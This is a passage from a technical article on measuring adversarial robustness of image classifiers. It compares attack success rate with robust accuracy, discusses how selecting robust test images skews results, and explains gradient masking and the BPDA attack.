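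Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. For some attacks they had only the altered pictures, so they used the identity to estimate ASR, taking the clean accuracy from a similar set. They tested this method on 36 models and 19 attacks for which they had both versions of every picture. Across these 684 combinations, the estimate was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93. The order of the models stayed consistent.

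Unlike PGD, those attacks changed the pictures without using the network's gradients, for example by laying geometric patterns over them. Such a change can happen to help the network classify a picture correctly. The error should be smaller for PGD, because every step is meant to raise the loss on the correct label. The error is zero if the evaluator counts every sample misclassified before the attack as a failure.

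### Wrong label or changed label?

The ASR formula compares the network's answer under attack with the correct label. Some researchers instead compare it with the network's answer on the original sample, so an attack succeeds whenever f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ). Carlini and colleagues note that both conventions are in use. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls the first the corrupted-instance definition and the second the prediction-change definition.

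The two definitions agree on clean-correct samples, because the network's original answer is the correct label. They differ on samples that the network misclassifies before the attack. Suppose the attack in the example also changes the answer on 150 of the 200 misclassified pictures, and 20 of these changes produce the correct label. Under the prediction-change definition, the attack succeeds on 470 of the 1,000 pictures, including the 20 that the network now classifies correctly.

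The prediction-change definition is useful when the data is unlabelled, and it is a reasonable measure of how stable a network's predictions are, but stable predictions can be wrong. A network that predicts "frog" for every CIFAR-10 image is perfectly stable and has a clean accuracy of 10%.

Both definitions assume that the alteration leaves the true answer unchanged. Diochnos and colleagues prefer a third definition, which compares the classifier's answer with the correct label of the altered input. For example, suppose a classifier has perfectly learned a rule that returns 1 only if both of its two binary inputs are 1. Changing the input from (1, 1) to (0, 1) changes the classifier's answer from 1 to 0, which counts as a successful attack under the first two definitions. But 0 is the correct answer for the new input, so the classifier made no error under the third. Diochnos and colleagues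 studied rules of this kind with more inputs and found that the definitions could give significantly different results.

Changes within a small perturbation budget usually don't alter the correct label of a photograph, and relabeling every altered picture would be impractical, so robustness tests on images nearly always use the original's label.

### When the two rates rank networks differently

Robust accuracy and ASR always rank attacks on a single network in the same order, because the clean accuracy is fixed, but they may rank results from different networks differently. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and on a later one by Pang and colleagues. The last two columns below are calculated from the networks' accuracies and the number of test images, 10,000.

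| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Pictures broken | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 4,310 of 8,714 | 49.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 80.89% | 43.48% | 3,741 of 8,089 | 46.2% |

The Mądry network has higher robust accuracy by 0.56 points, but the Pang network has a lower ASR by 3.3 points. The Pang network classifies 625 fewer pictures correctly before the attack and loses 569 fewer to it, so it ends up 56 behind. The same reversal occurs with larger gaps. In Croce and Hein's results, a network by Zhang and Wang has 89.98% clean and 36.64% robust accuracy, while one by Jang and colleagues has 78.91% and 34.95%. Zhang and Wang's network is 1.69 points better on robust accuracy, but its ASR is higher, at 59.3% against 55.7%.

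*RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on strong defences, uses ASR because robust accuracy depends on a network's clean performance as well as its resistance to attack. But ASR still depends partly on clean performance, even though it is calculated only over samples the network classifies correctly before the attack. The pictures that a network barely gets right are likely to be the easiest to attack. If a change in training makes the network misclassify those pictures even without an attack, they drop out of the calculation and the ASR falls, which makes the network look more robust.

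The Mądry network shows how large this effect could be. Suppose it misclassified, even without an attack, 625 of the pictures that it now gets wrong only under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy would fall to 80.89% and its robust accuracy would stay at 44.04%, yet its ASR would improve from 49.5% to 45.6%, which is lower than the Pang network's. In the extreme case, the network that always answers "frog" has an ASR of zero.

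ASR is therefore useful for comparing attacks on one network, or for describing how much of a network's existing performance an attacker can destroy. Robust accuracy is better for choosing between defences because it covers all the test samples. It still needs to be reported alongside clean accuracy, because Carlini and colleagues point out that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm.

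If a share p of inputs is attacked, a rough estimate of the expected accuracy is (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy. On these figures, the Zhang and Wang network gives more correct answers than the Pang network when fewer than about 57% of inputs are attacked. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which is often unrealistic for a system that has to resist attackers.

### The worst case for each sample

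A sample counts as broken if any restart succeeds, and the same rule applies when an evaluator runs several different attacks. Neither the average success rate of the attacks nor the rate of the best one can replace this per-sample check.

Suppose attacks A and B each break four of ten clean-correct samples, numbered 1 to 10. Each has an ASR of 40%, but their combined rate depends on how much they overlap:

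| Broken by A | Broken by B | Broken by at least one | Combined ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 40% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 60% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 | 80% |

The combined rate can never be lower than the best single rate or higher than the sum of the rates. Only the records for individual samples show where it falls between those limits. Written as a formula, with cᵢₐ equal to 1 if sample i is classified correctly both before and under attack a, and 0 otherwise:

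worst-case robust accuracy = (1/n) × the sum over i of the minimum over a of cᵢₐ

Taking the minimum after averaging would give the accuracy under the single best attack, which is the same as or higher than the per-sample result. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-sample method, although they say the best single attack often comes close to it. Croce and Hein's results mostly support this. On the Mądry network, the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks left 44.28% accuracy, and all four together left 44.04%. For a network by Carmon and colleagues, the difference was 0.01 points, or one picture. But for one by Wang and Zhang, using all four attacks lowered accuracy from 29.10% to 26.93%, because the attacks succeeded on partly different pictures.

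When two defences are tested against the same set of attacks, the per-sample rule also gives each defence a single figure. This prevents inconclusive comparisons in which defence A does better against one attack and defence B does better against another.

With restarts, the rate also depends on whether it counts samples or altered versions. *DecisionRobust* reports both a sample-level ASR, which counts a sample as broken if any of its altered versions succeeds, and a candidate-level ASR, which is the share of all altered versions that succeed. If each sample gets ten restarts and exactly one works, the sample-level ASR is 100% and the candidate-level ASR is 10%. The sample-level rate is right for an attacker who can try every version. The candidate-level rate describes an attacker who gets one try with a randomly chosen version, and could suit a system that blocks users after one failed attempt.

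Some defences use random numbers, so the same altered picture may get a different label each time. One successful attack is therefore weaker evidence than it would be against an ordinary network. Croce and Hein repeated the evaluation of such defences five times and, for each picture, used the attack that did better on average over the five runs.

### Success at every budget

The rates so far are each for a single budget, but evaluators can also measure how robustness changes as the budget grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting robustness as a function of the budget ε. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) defines the curve as the share of samples for which some change of size ε or less produces a wrong label. At ε = 0, the curve equals the ordinary error rate because it includes samples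 that are misclassified without any change.

The curve contains the same information as a list of distances. Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify sample i, with dᵢ = 0 if the sample is already misclassified. Then robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of all samples with dᵢ > ε, and ASR is the share of clean-correct samples with dᵢ ≤ ε. Take five pictures, one of them misclassified from the start and the others with smallest changes of 2, 5, 9 and 12 on the 0-to-255 scale:

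| Budget | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 60% | 25% |
| 8/255 | 40% | 50% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 100% |

The median smallest successful change is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the samples. For the four clean-correct pictures here, the ASR is 50% at any budget from 5/255 up to just below 9/255, so the median is by convention the midpoint, 7/255. Including the misclassified picture, whose distance is zero, lowers the median to 5/255. Reports therefore need to state which samples a median covers, just as they do for a rate.

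Some attacks search directly for the smallest successful change to each sample, so a single run gives all the distances. PGD works within a fixed budget, so Dong and colleagues searched for the smallest budget that succeeds on each sample. If PGD succeeds at 8/255, the evaluator tries 4/255, and if that fails, 6/255, halving the interval each time. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead gave PGD a budget so large that the projection never took effect, used small steps, and stopped at the first wrong label. They summarised the results by the distortion needed to make the network misclassify 90% of the samples. For one adversarially trained network that recognised vegetable seeds in 64 by 64 pixel images, that distortion was a mean squared error of 0.000667, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 6.6/255.

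The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest distance that would change the model's prediction, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. On the same MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, the median L2 distance was 3.24 with an older attack by Carlini and Wagner and 1.15 with the one that Brendel and colleagues introduced. Brendel and colleagues reported medians for L2 attacks but success rates for L-infinity attacks, because PGD takes a budget as an input. They chose each L-infinity budget so that the best attack left about 50% accuracy, because differences between attacks are harder to see when accuracy is near zero or close to its clean level.

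When PGD is run separately at each budget, its measured success rate can fall as the budget grows, which would be impossible if the curve were based on each picture's exact distance to its nearest adversarial example. PGD might break a picture at 4/255 and fail at 8/255, even though the first altered picture is also within the larger budget. The evaluator should therefore count a success at one budget as a success at all larger budgets. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, no network can do better than guessing because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker can turn any picture into solid grey.

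Two networks' curves can cross, which means that the choice of budget decides which one looks more robust. Risse and colleagues tested small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. The share of test pictures misclassified under attack was as follows for standard adversarial training and for a method that trains on a provable bound on the loss:

| Budget | Adversarial training | Provable-bound training |
|---|---|---|
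| 1/255 | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% |

Adversarial training was better at the smallest budget and much worse at the largest. A paper that reported only one of these rows would not show that the order can change with the budget. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for a single budget.

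Testing at a single budget can also hide overfitting to that budget. Risse and colleagues examined MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 and found that the slope of the curves changed at about that value. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just beyond the budget for many samples. Such a network would score well at 0.1 but lose much of its accuracy at a slightly larger budget.

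## How are robust samples chosen, and what does choosing them do to a result?

Some images are much harder to attack than others, so measured robustness depends on which images the evaluator attacks. An evaluator may select hard images deliberately, to study them, or accidentally, through a filter that looks harmless. Either way, the selection can change the result by more than most defences do.

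### What the label "ε-robust" means

A sample is ε-robust if a given model still classifies it correctly after a given attack with budget ε. Whether a sample is ε-robust therefore depends on the model, attack and budget as well as the sample itself. For example, at ε = 0.05, the two-pixel picture in the earlier ReLU example is robust to PGD started from the original picture, but not to PGD with enough random starts.

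*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) used pointwise robustness, which requires that every input within distance ε of the sample gets the same label. This is stricter than calling a sample ε-robust, which requires only that one attack fails on the sample.

In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) sort samples by the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer, the same kind of distance used in robustness curves. They call a sample attackable if that size is below a strict threshold and robust if it is above a more generous one. Samples in between get neither label. A sample is universally robust if it is robust for every model in a chosen set, so adding a model can shrink the universally robust group but never enlarge it.

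Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used thresholds of 0.05 and 0.39, with distances measured by FGSM. They found that different attacks ranked the samples in nearly the same order on ordinary classifiers, and so suggest that switching attacks only requires new thresholds. But a defence that disables one of the attacks could easily change the ranking.

### Selecting the samples

A careful selection of ε-robust pictures goes as follows:

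1. Collect labelled pictures that played no part in training the models.
2. Choose the selection models, the attack with all its settings, and one or more budgets.
3. Run every selection model on the unaltered pictures and keep those that all of them label correctly.
4. Attack each remaining picture once for each model, because PGD follows that model's own gradients.
5. Keep a picture if every model still labels its own attacked version correctly.
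6. Record the largest budget that each picture survives, and count the pictures left in each class.
7. Test the selected pictures on models that took no part in the selection.

One reason to choose robust samples is to find out why some inputs resist attack. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) argues that a sample close to the decision boundary can be robust only within a small distance, because images of another class lie beyond that distance. Its training method therefore estimates a separate perturbation budget for each sample. The average budget settled at around 11 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, above the usual 8, but some samples' budgets ended up well above 8 and others below it.

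Selecting robust samples can also show whether a test set is unusually easy. If a new set contains far more ε-robust pictures than a random draw from a standard set, a high score on it is weak evidence that the defence works. Reporting a defence's accuracy on the easy pictures as if it applied to pictures in general is misleading.

### From a million pictures to 15,554

In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) selected samples this way with networks trained on ImageNet. They used keywords to download 1,000 pictures from Flickr for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, taking only pictures from the previous two years to make overlap with ImageNet unlikely.

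Three networks, DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, agreed on the correct label for 434,337 of the million pictures. The researchers call these pictures easy and ran PGD on each one with budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. At 0.01, or about 2.5/255, only 15,554 pictures kept their correct label on all the networks, which is 3.6% of the easy pictures and 1.6% of the original million.

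The surviving pictures are spread very unevenly across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. No pictures survived in 396 classes, and the other 604 have a mean of 25.75 pictures but a median of 7. A score on this set therefore gives no information about the 396 empty classes and depends mostly on a few classes with many pictures.

Pestana and colleagues compared groups of 5,000 selected pictures with random ImageNet subsets of the same size. The networks had no defence. These are their accuracies under PGD, with the range over three subsets for the random pictures and the first group for the selected ones:

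| Pictures and budget | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ε = 0.01 | 0–0.7% | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Selected, ε = 0.01 | 54.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Selected, ε = 0.02 | 26.1% | 45.0% | 54.6% |
| Selected, ε = 0.04 | 10.9% | 17.7% | 22.9% |

At ε = 0.01, the same undefended DenseNet looks either completely vulnerable or completely robust, depending on which images are selected for the test. The advantage of selecting robust images shrinks quickly as ε grows, so most of them are robust only to very small changes.

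The random subsets came from ImageNet and the selected groups from Flickr, so this comparison mixes the effects of selection and source. The paper also includes a fairer control using groups of unselected pictures from the same Flickr collection. On the first of these groups, all three networks scored 0% under PGD at 0.01, so the difference in source explains little of the gap.

### What selection does to a defence's score

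The study then added two defences that process a picture before the network classifies it. BaRT applies a random sequence of transformations, such as blurring and JPEG compression, from a pool of 25. ResUpNet tries to repair the picture's brightness channel, where its designers found that adversarial changes matter most. By the paper's definition, the attack targets the bare classifier and the defence then cleans up the result, so these figures do not show how either defence would do against an attacker who planned for it. At ε = 0.01 the accuracies were:

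| Network | Flickr pictures | No defence | BaRT | ResUpNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Unselected | 0% | 1.1% | 12.0% |
| VGG | Selected | 54.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
| ResNet | Unselected | 0% | 5.9% | 28.0% |
| ResNet | Selected | 99.8% | 93.9% | 86.0% |
| DenseNet | Unselected | 0% | 13.0% | 37.0% |
| DenseNet | Selected | 100% | 95.9% | 90.6% |

A test of ResUpNet with ResNet on the selected pictures alone would show 86% accuracy under PGD. That would look excellent, although the defence lowered accuracy on those pictures by 13.8 points. It raised accuracy by 28 points on the unselected pictures, but its score there was much less impressive. The selection also changes how the defences rank. BaRT beats ResUpNet on the selected pictures for both ResNet and DenseNet, mainly because it lowers accuracy less on pictures that needed no defence, but it loses to ResUpNet on the unselected ones.

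Pestana and colleagues also claim that robust pictures are "defense-friendly", meaning that a defence can recover them more easily if a stronger attack does break them. The results at ε = 0.04 support this. ShuffleNet, a small network that was not used to select the pictures, classified 5.8% of the selected pictures correctly without a defence and 56.7% with ResUpNet, so the defence corrected at least 54% of the network's errors. On the unselected pictures, ShuffleNet scored 0% without the defence and 1.6% with it.

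A selected test set can therefore make a defence look better than it is, because many of its pictures don't need defending at small budgets, and those that do at larger budgets are easier to repair. The paper warns that some earlier researchers testing defences chose their clean pictures by hand and reported nearly 100% accuracy, but it doesn't identify their work.

### How much of the result is circular

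A picture was selected only if PGD with a budget of 0.01 failed against both ResNet and DenseNet, so the networks' scores of 99.8% and 100% under the same attack and budget are almost guaranteed. These scores show that the attack gives nearly the same result when repeated. Evidence that robustness is partly a property of the picture has to come from networks that weren't used to select the pictures.

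VGG appears to be such a network, and its 54% is far above its score on random pictures. But the researchers describe the set of models inconsistently. They list DenseNet, ResNet and Inception when explaining the selection, but their implementation details say they created adversarial images for VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Neither list fits all the results. If they had used VGG to select pictures under attack, it should have scored close to 100%. The first list implies that they used Inception, yet it scored only 87.2% on the selected pictures at 0.01. They may have used Inception only to filter the unaltered pictures, though they don't say so.

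The best evidence comes from three other networks that appear in none of these descriptions. At ε = 0.01, without a defence, all three scored 0% on the unselected pictures. On the selected ones, MobileNet scored 55.4%, ShuffleNet 41.3% and MNASNet 57.9%. Roughly half of the robustness therefore carried over to networks not used in the selection. At ε = 0.04, the three scored between 5.8% and 8.6%.

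The exact percentages may be unreliable. The second and third selected groups have identical accuracies for every network and attack in the paper's main comparison. This is very unlikely for two different groups of pictures and suggests a copying error. VGG's clean accuracy on the first selected group is 99.2% in one set of results and 89.8% in another. These problems are too small to explain a gap between 0% and about 50%.

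Robustness may carry over only partly because there is more than one kind of adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds. Some change patterns that most networks learn from the data, while others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit a blind spot of one trained network. To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. An altered picture counts as a bug if the copies' average output for it is nearly the same as for the original.

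When a 100-step PGD attack was run on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a sizable share of the successful adversarial examples at small budgets were bugs, while most of those at larger budgets changed shared patterns. If the same holds for ImageNet networks, a picture survives a budget of 0.01 partly because it avoids the selection models' blind spots, and another network will have different blind spots. Selection at a small budget with a single network would then reflect that network more than the pictures.

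### Three scores for a dataset

Pestana and colleagues propose three scores for how hard a dataset is to attack. Each score depends on the model and attack used, so it does not measure how hard the dataset is to attack in general.

The Adversarial Robust Dataset (ARD) score is the share of pictures whose label stays the same under attack:

ARD = (the number of i for which M(xᵢ′) = M(xᵢ)) / (the number of pictures)

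M is the model and xᵢ′ is the attacked version of picture xᵢ. ARD equals one minus the attack success rate when success means changing the model's prediction, so it is not the same as robust accuracy. At ε = 0.01, the unselected groups had ARD scores between 0.03 and 0.08, while the selected groups scored 0.51 to 0.53 with VGG and 1.00 with the two selection models.

The Adversarial Minimum Perturbation (AMP) score is the smallest budget at which the attack changes the labels of at least a chosen share of the pictures. The algorithm starts with a budget of ε = 0 and raises it in steps, listing the pictures whose labels change at each step. As printed, it doesn't clear the list between steps, so it counts a picture again at each budget that changes its label. Suppose an attack changes the labels of 30 of 100 pictures at one budget, and of the same 30 and 15 more at the next. The list then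 has 75 entries and passes a 70% threshold, although only 45 pictures have changed labels.

This error seems to have affected the published scores. VGG's ARD score on the first selected group is 0.11 at ε = 0.04, so PGD had changed 89% of the labels at that budget. Changing 90% of them should require a budget above 0.04, but the AMP score for a 90% threshold is 0.01.

The Adversarial Defense-friendly (ADF) score should give the share of pictures that regain the right label after the defence processes them. The printed algorithm omits the defence and applies the same test as ARD. The experiments evidently used the defences, since the reported scores for BaRT and ResUpNet differ. If D is the defence, the test should probably be M(D(xᵢ′)) = M(xᵢ).

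Even with that correction, ADF divides by all the pictures and counts those the attack never broke as successes for the defence. For ResNet on the first selected group at 0.01, ResUpNet's ADF score was 0.85, although the ARD score without any defence was 1.00. Dividing the number of repaired pictures by the number broken would separate the defence's effect from the ease of the test set.

### Predicting robustness from the picture

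Running PGD on a million pictures with several networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for faster ways to identify robust samples. The model's confidence is a poor guide. Pestana and colleagues found that the gap between ResNet's two highest logits was larger for many non-robust pictures than for robust ones. Raina and Gales trained small detectors on the internal representations of three networks, and these predicted which samples would be attackable or robust for a fourth network better than confidence scores did.

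Pestana and colleagues trained classifiers to sort pictures directly into robust and non-robust, using the 15,554 selected pictures and an equal number of others. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) given 72 measures of greyscale texture reached 75.0% accuracy, and a ResNet-152 given the whole picture reached 88.6%. The most useful texture measure was how much neighbouring pixels differ in brightness, and pictures with larger differences were less likely to be robust.

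These results make it plausible that smooth pictures are harder to attack, but a classifier could also do well partly by recognising what a picture shows. The robust pictures come from only 604 classes and are concentrated in a few of them, and the paper doesn't mention matching the non-robust pictures to them by class. Comparing robust and non-robust pictures within each class would show whether smoothness matters apart from class.

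The classifier is also less useful for finding robust pictures than its accuracy suggests, because robust pictures are rare. On a set in which about half of the pictures are robust, ResNet-152 found 91.3% of the robust ones, and 85.3% of the pictures it labelled robust were robust. Only 3.6% of the 434,337 easy pictures are robust. If the classifier's error rates stayed the same on those pictures, fewer than one in five of the pictures it flagged would be robust. Someone selecting pictures this way would still need to attack them to check that they are robust.

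### Keeping only the pictures that every model gets right

A milder form of selection is very common when researchers attack several networks on the same pictures. They keep only the pictures that all the networks classify correctly before the attack. Unlike the usual clean-correct filter for a single network, this also discards pictures that the network under test classifies correctly but another network does not.

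The filter can remove most of a test set. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues applied it with seven networks and kept 19,025 pictures, 38% of ImageNet's validation set. They call the result a best-case analysis because the filter removes every picture that is hard for at least one network.

The filter can change a comparison between defences. In an invented example with 1,000 test pictures, defence A classifies 900 correctly before the attack, defence B classifies 800 correctly, and both classify the same 750 correctly.

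| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Still correct under attack, all 1,000 pictures | 500 (50.0%) | 480 (48.0%) |
| Still correct under attack, the 750 shared pictures | 460 (61.3%) | 475 (63.3%) |

The filter raises both scores by more than ten points and reverses the ranking of the two defences. Defence A correctly classified 150 pictures that B got wrong, and still classified 40 of them correctly under attack, but the filter discards all 150. Adding a third defence to the comparison would remove more pictures and change A's score again, even though A itself had not changed.

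The filter is appropriate in studies of transfer, which test whether an adversarial example made with one network also fools another, because both networks must classify the original correctly. Ozbulak and colleagues found that random noise or a change in contrast was enough to change at least one network's answer on 9,615 of the 19,025 pictures left after filtering. Adversarial examples made from these fragile pictures transferred at a very different rate from those made from the other 9,410.

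They also report that transfer success can differ by up to 12.5% between random draws of 1,000 pictures from the filtered set. That is an extreme case, because at a success rate near 50%, the difference between two independent draws of that size has a standard deviation of only about 2.2 percentage points. They measured this on transfer attacks with a large perturbation budget of 38/255, and white-box PGD may vary less.

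### Differences between classes

Choosing robust pictures also changes the mix of classes, because robustness varies widely between classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 71.9% on ships and 21.2% on cats under a 10-step PGD attack. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures in each class, so selecting the pictures this model classified correctly under attack would leave about 719 ships and 212 cats.

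Selecting samples without regard to their robustness can still bias the result if it changes the class balance. Replacing all the cats in the CIFAR-10 test set with typical ships would raise this network's overall robust accuracy by about five percentage points. The test set would still have 10,000 pictures, and a reader who saw only the overall accuracy couldn't tell that the classes had changed.

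Adversarial training often makes these differences larger, according to *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025), which reduces them by modifying the training labels. Most work on the problem has tried to train fairer networks, but *GF-Score* (2026) audits a trained network for gaps between classes without attacking it. An evaluator who has already run PGD can calculate each class's robust accuracy from the per-sample records, without further attacks.

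### The "robust dataset" that nobody selected

"Robust dataset" has another meaning in the literature, which is easy to confuse with a set of ε-robust pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed new training pictures to find out whether ordinary networks are vulnerable because they rely on non-robust features. These are patterns that help to predict the label but that a small change can reverse.

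The construction starts with an adversarially trained network. Let g(x) be the numbers in its last layer before the logits when it sees a training picture x. For each x, the researchers took an unrelated training picture, or random noise in one version, and changed it by gradient descent to solve:

minimise ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂ over all valid pictures xᵣ

The resulting picture xᵣ gets the label of x. The robust network computes nearly the same features for xᵣ as for x. Any other pattern in xᵣ comes mostly from the unrelated starting point, so it should be useless for predicting the label. The procedure doesn't include a test of whether a picture is still classified correctly under attack.

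They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples. With an L2 budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was as follows:

| Pictures attacked | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The constructed training set | 77.33% |
| A test set constructed in the same way | 62.49% |
| The standard CIFAR-10 test set | 48.27% |

Only the last figure measures robustness on ordinary pictures, and it is far above the 4.49% for a network with ordinary training on the original pictures. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fall from 77.33% to 62.49% to the usual gap between training and test data, and the further fall of 14 points to the difference between constructed and ordinary pictures. Here again, the same network looks more robust because of the pictures it is tested on, in this case constructed ones.

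Crawford and colleagues found that the construction leaves some non-robust features in the pictures. When they repeated the experiment with a budget of 8/255, ordinary training on the constructed pictures gave a robust accuracy of only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% with adversarial training. They think the remaining non-robust features explain the gap.

### Rules for choosing and disclosing a subset

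The safest subset for comparing defences is a random one that the evaluator draws before running any attack. Drawing the same number of images from each class prevents chance differences in the class mix. Publishing the image identifiers lets other groups attack the same images, which they can't do from a description like "1,000 random ImageNet images". The evaluator should also keep the first draw, because redrawing until the result looks right is an undisclosed way of selecting by robustness.

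If a study compares several networks only on the pictures they all classify correctly, it should also report each network's robust accuracy on the full sample. This selection removes pictures that some networks classified correctly and others did not. Counting how many correctly classified pictures each network lost shows whether the selection affected one network more than the others.

Readers need a fuller description of a subset selected for robustness, including the exact selection models, the attack and its settings, the budget, whether a picture had to resist the attack on every model or only one, and the number of pictures left after each step and in each class. A defence's score on such a subset means little without two baselines: the same network's score without the defence on the same pictures, and the defended network's score on a random sample.

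Results on the networks used to select the pictures should not count as evidence that the pictures are robust. If there are too few networks to reserve some for testing, the evaluator can split them in half, select pictures with one half and test on the other, then swap the halves and repeat.

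## When does PGD report robustness that is not there?

Even on a fair sample of test images, PGD can miss adversarial examples well within the perturbation budget. Sometimes the evaluator has set up the attack badly, and more steps or a better step size will fix it. In other cases, adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and extra steps don't fix it because each one still follows an unhelpful gradient.

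### Gradients that vanish

The most common loss in PGD attacks, cross-entropy, can cause the problem on its own. Let z₁ … z_K be the logits and pᵢ the probability that the model gives to class i, which is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. For a picture with correct class y, the loss is:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(the sum over j of e^(zⱼ))

Differentiating the last term with respect to the picture gives the sum over i of pᵢ∇zᵢ, so the gradient of the loss is:

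∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum over i ≠ y of pᵢ∇zᵢ

The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_y is the total probability of the wrong classes. Substituting this gives:

∇L = the sum over i ≠ y of pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y)

Every term in the gradient is multiplied by the probability of a wrong class. If the model is nearly certain of the correct class, these probabilities are close to zero and so is the gradient, even where a small change to the picture would change the logits a lot.

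An L-infinity attack uses just the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient stops it only when rounding makes the gradient zero. Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, and the smallest positive number in that format is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Once the correct logit is more than about 104 above all the others, every wrong-class probability rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and the attack leaves the picture unchanged.

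The frog picture from the beginning had logits of 5 for frog, 3 for deer and 0 for the other classes, which gives deer a probability of 0.11. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 increases the gap between frog and deer from 2 to 200 and reduces the deer probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero. The new network gives every picture the same label as the old one, so it has the same adversarial examples, but PGD with cross-entropy can no longer find any for this picture.

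Croce and Hein ran this experiment in reverse on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They attacked 1,000 test pictures with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Division by a positive constant keeps the logits in the same order, so the four versions make identical decisions and have the same true robust accuracy. Any difference between the four measurements is therefore an error of the attack. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make PGD work and give a much more accurate result.

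The network's designers reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%, fairly close to the 40.22% later measured with AutoAttack. But an evaluator who used only the cross-entropy loss could have reported nearly twice as much, since even Croce and Hein's improved PGD left accuracy at 79.67% with that loss.

An attacker with white-box access can rescale the logits or choose a loss whose gradient doesn't vanish. The CW loss is a difference between logits, so it avoids the probabilities. Croce and Hein note that its value still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too. Their replacement loss removes that dependence by dividing by another difference between logits.

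### Nine defences from one conference

Some defences break the gradient by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this kind of gradient masking "obfuscated gradients". They examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, under each paper's stated threat model.

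| Defence | Source of the bad gradients | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Non-differentiable step | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Non-differentiable and random steps | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Classed as non-differentiable | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
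| PixelDefend | Very long computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Very long computation | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The CIFAR-10 budget was 0.031, or about 8/255, except for cascade adversarial training, where it was 0.015. Local intrinsic dimensionality was designed to detect adversarial examples, not as a defence. Where a paper combined its defence with adversarial training, the table gives the result for the defence alone.

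All nine papers had argued that their defences resisted attackers who knew about the defence. So the designers had considered adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested, but most had not found one that worked.

### Replacing a useless gradient

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.67. The code changes only when the pixel crosses a threshold. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel.

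Athalye and colleagues solved this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A network's forward pass computes the logits from the picture, and its backward pass computes the gradient, working from the loss back to the picture. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the attack always uses the defended model's real output. In the backward pass, it replaces the troublesome component with a similar function that has a useful derivative. For thermometer encoding, the researchers replaced each sudden jump with a ramp that rises steadily above the threshold.

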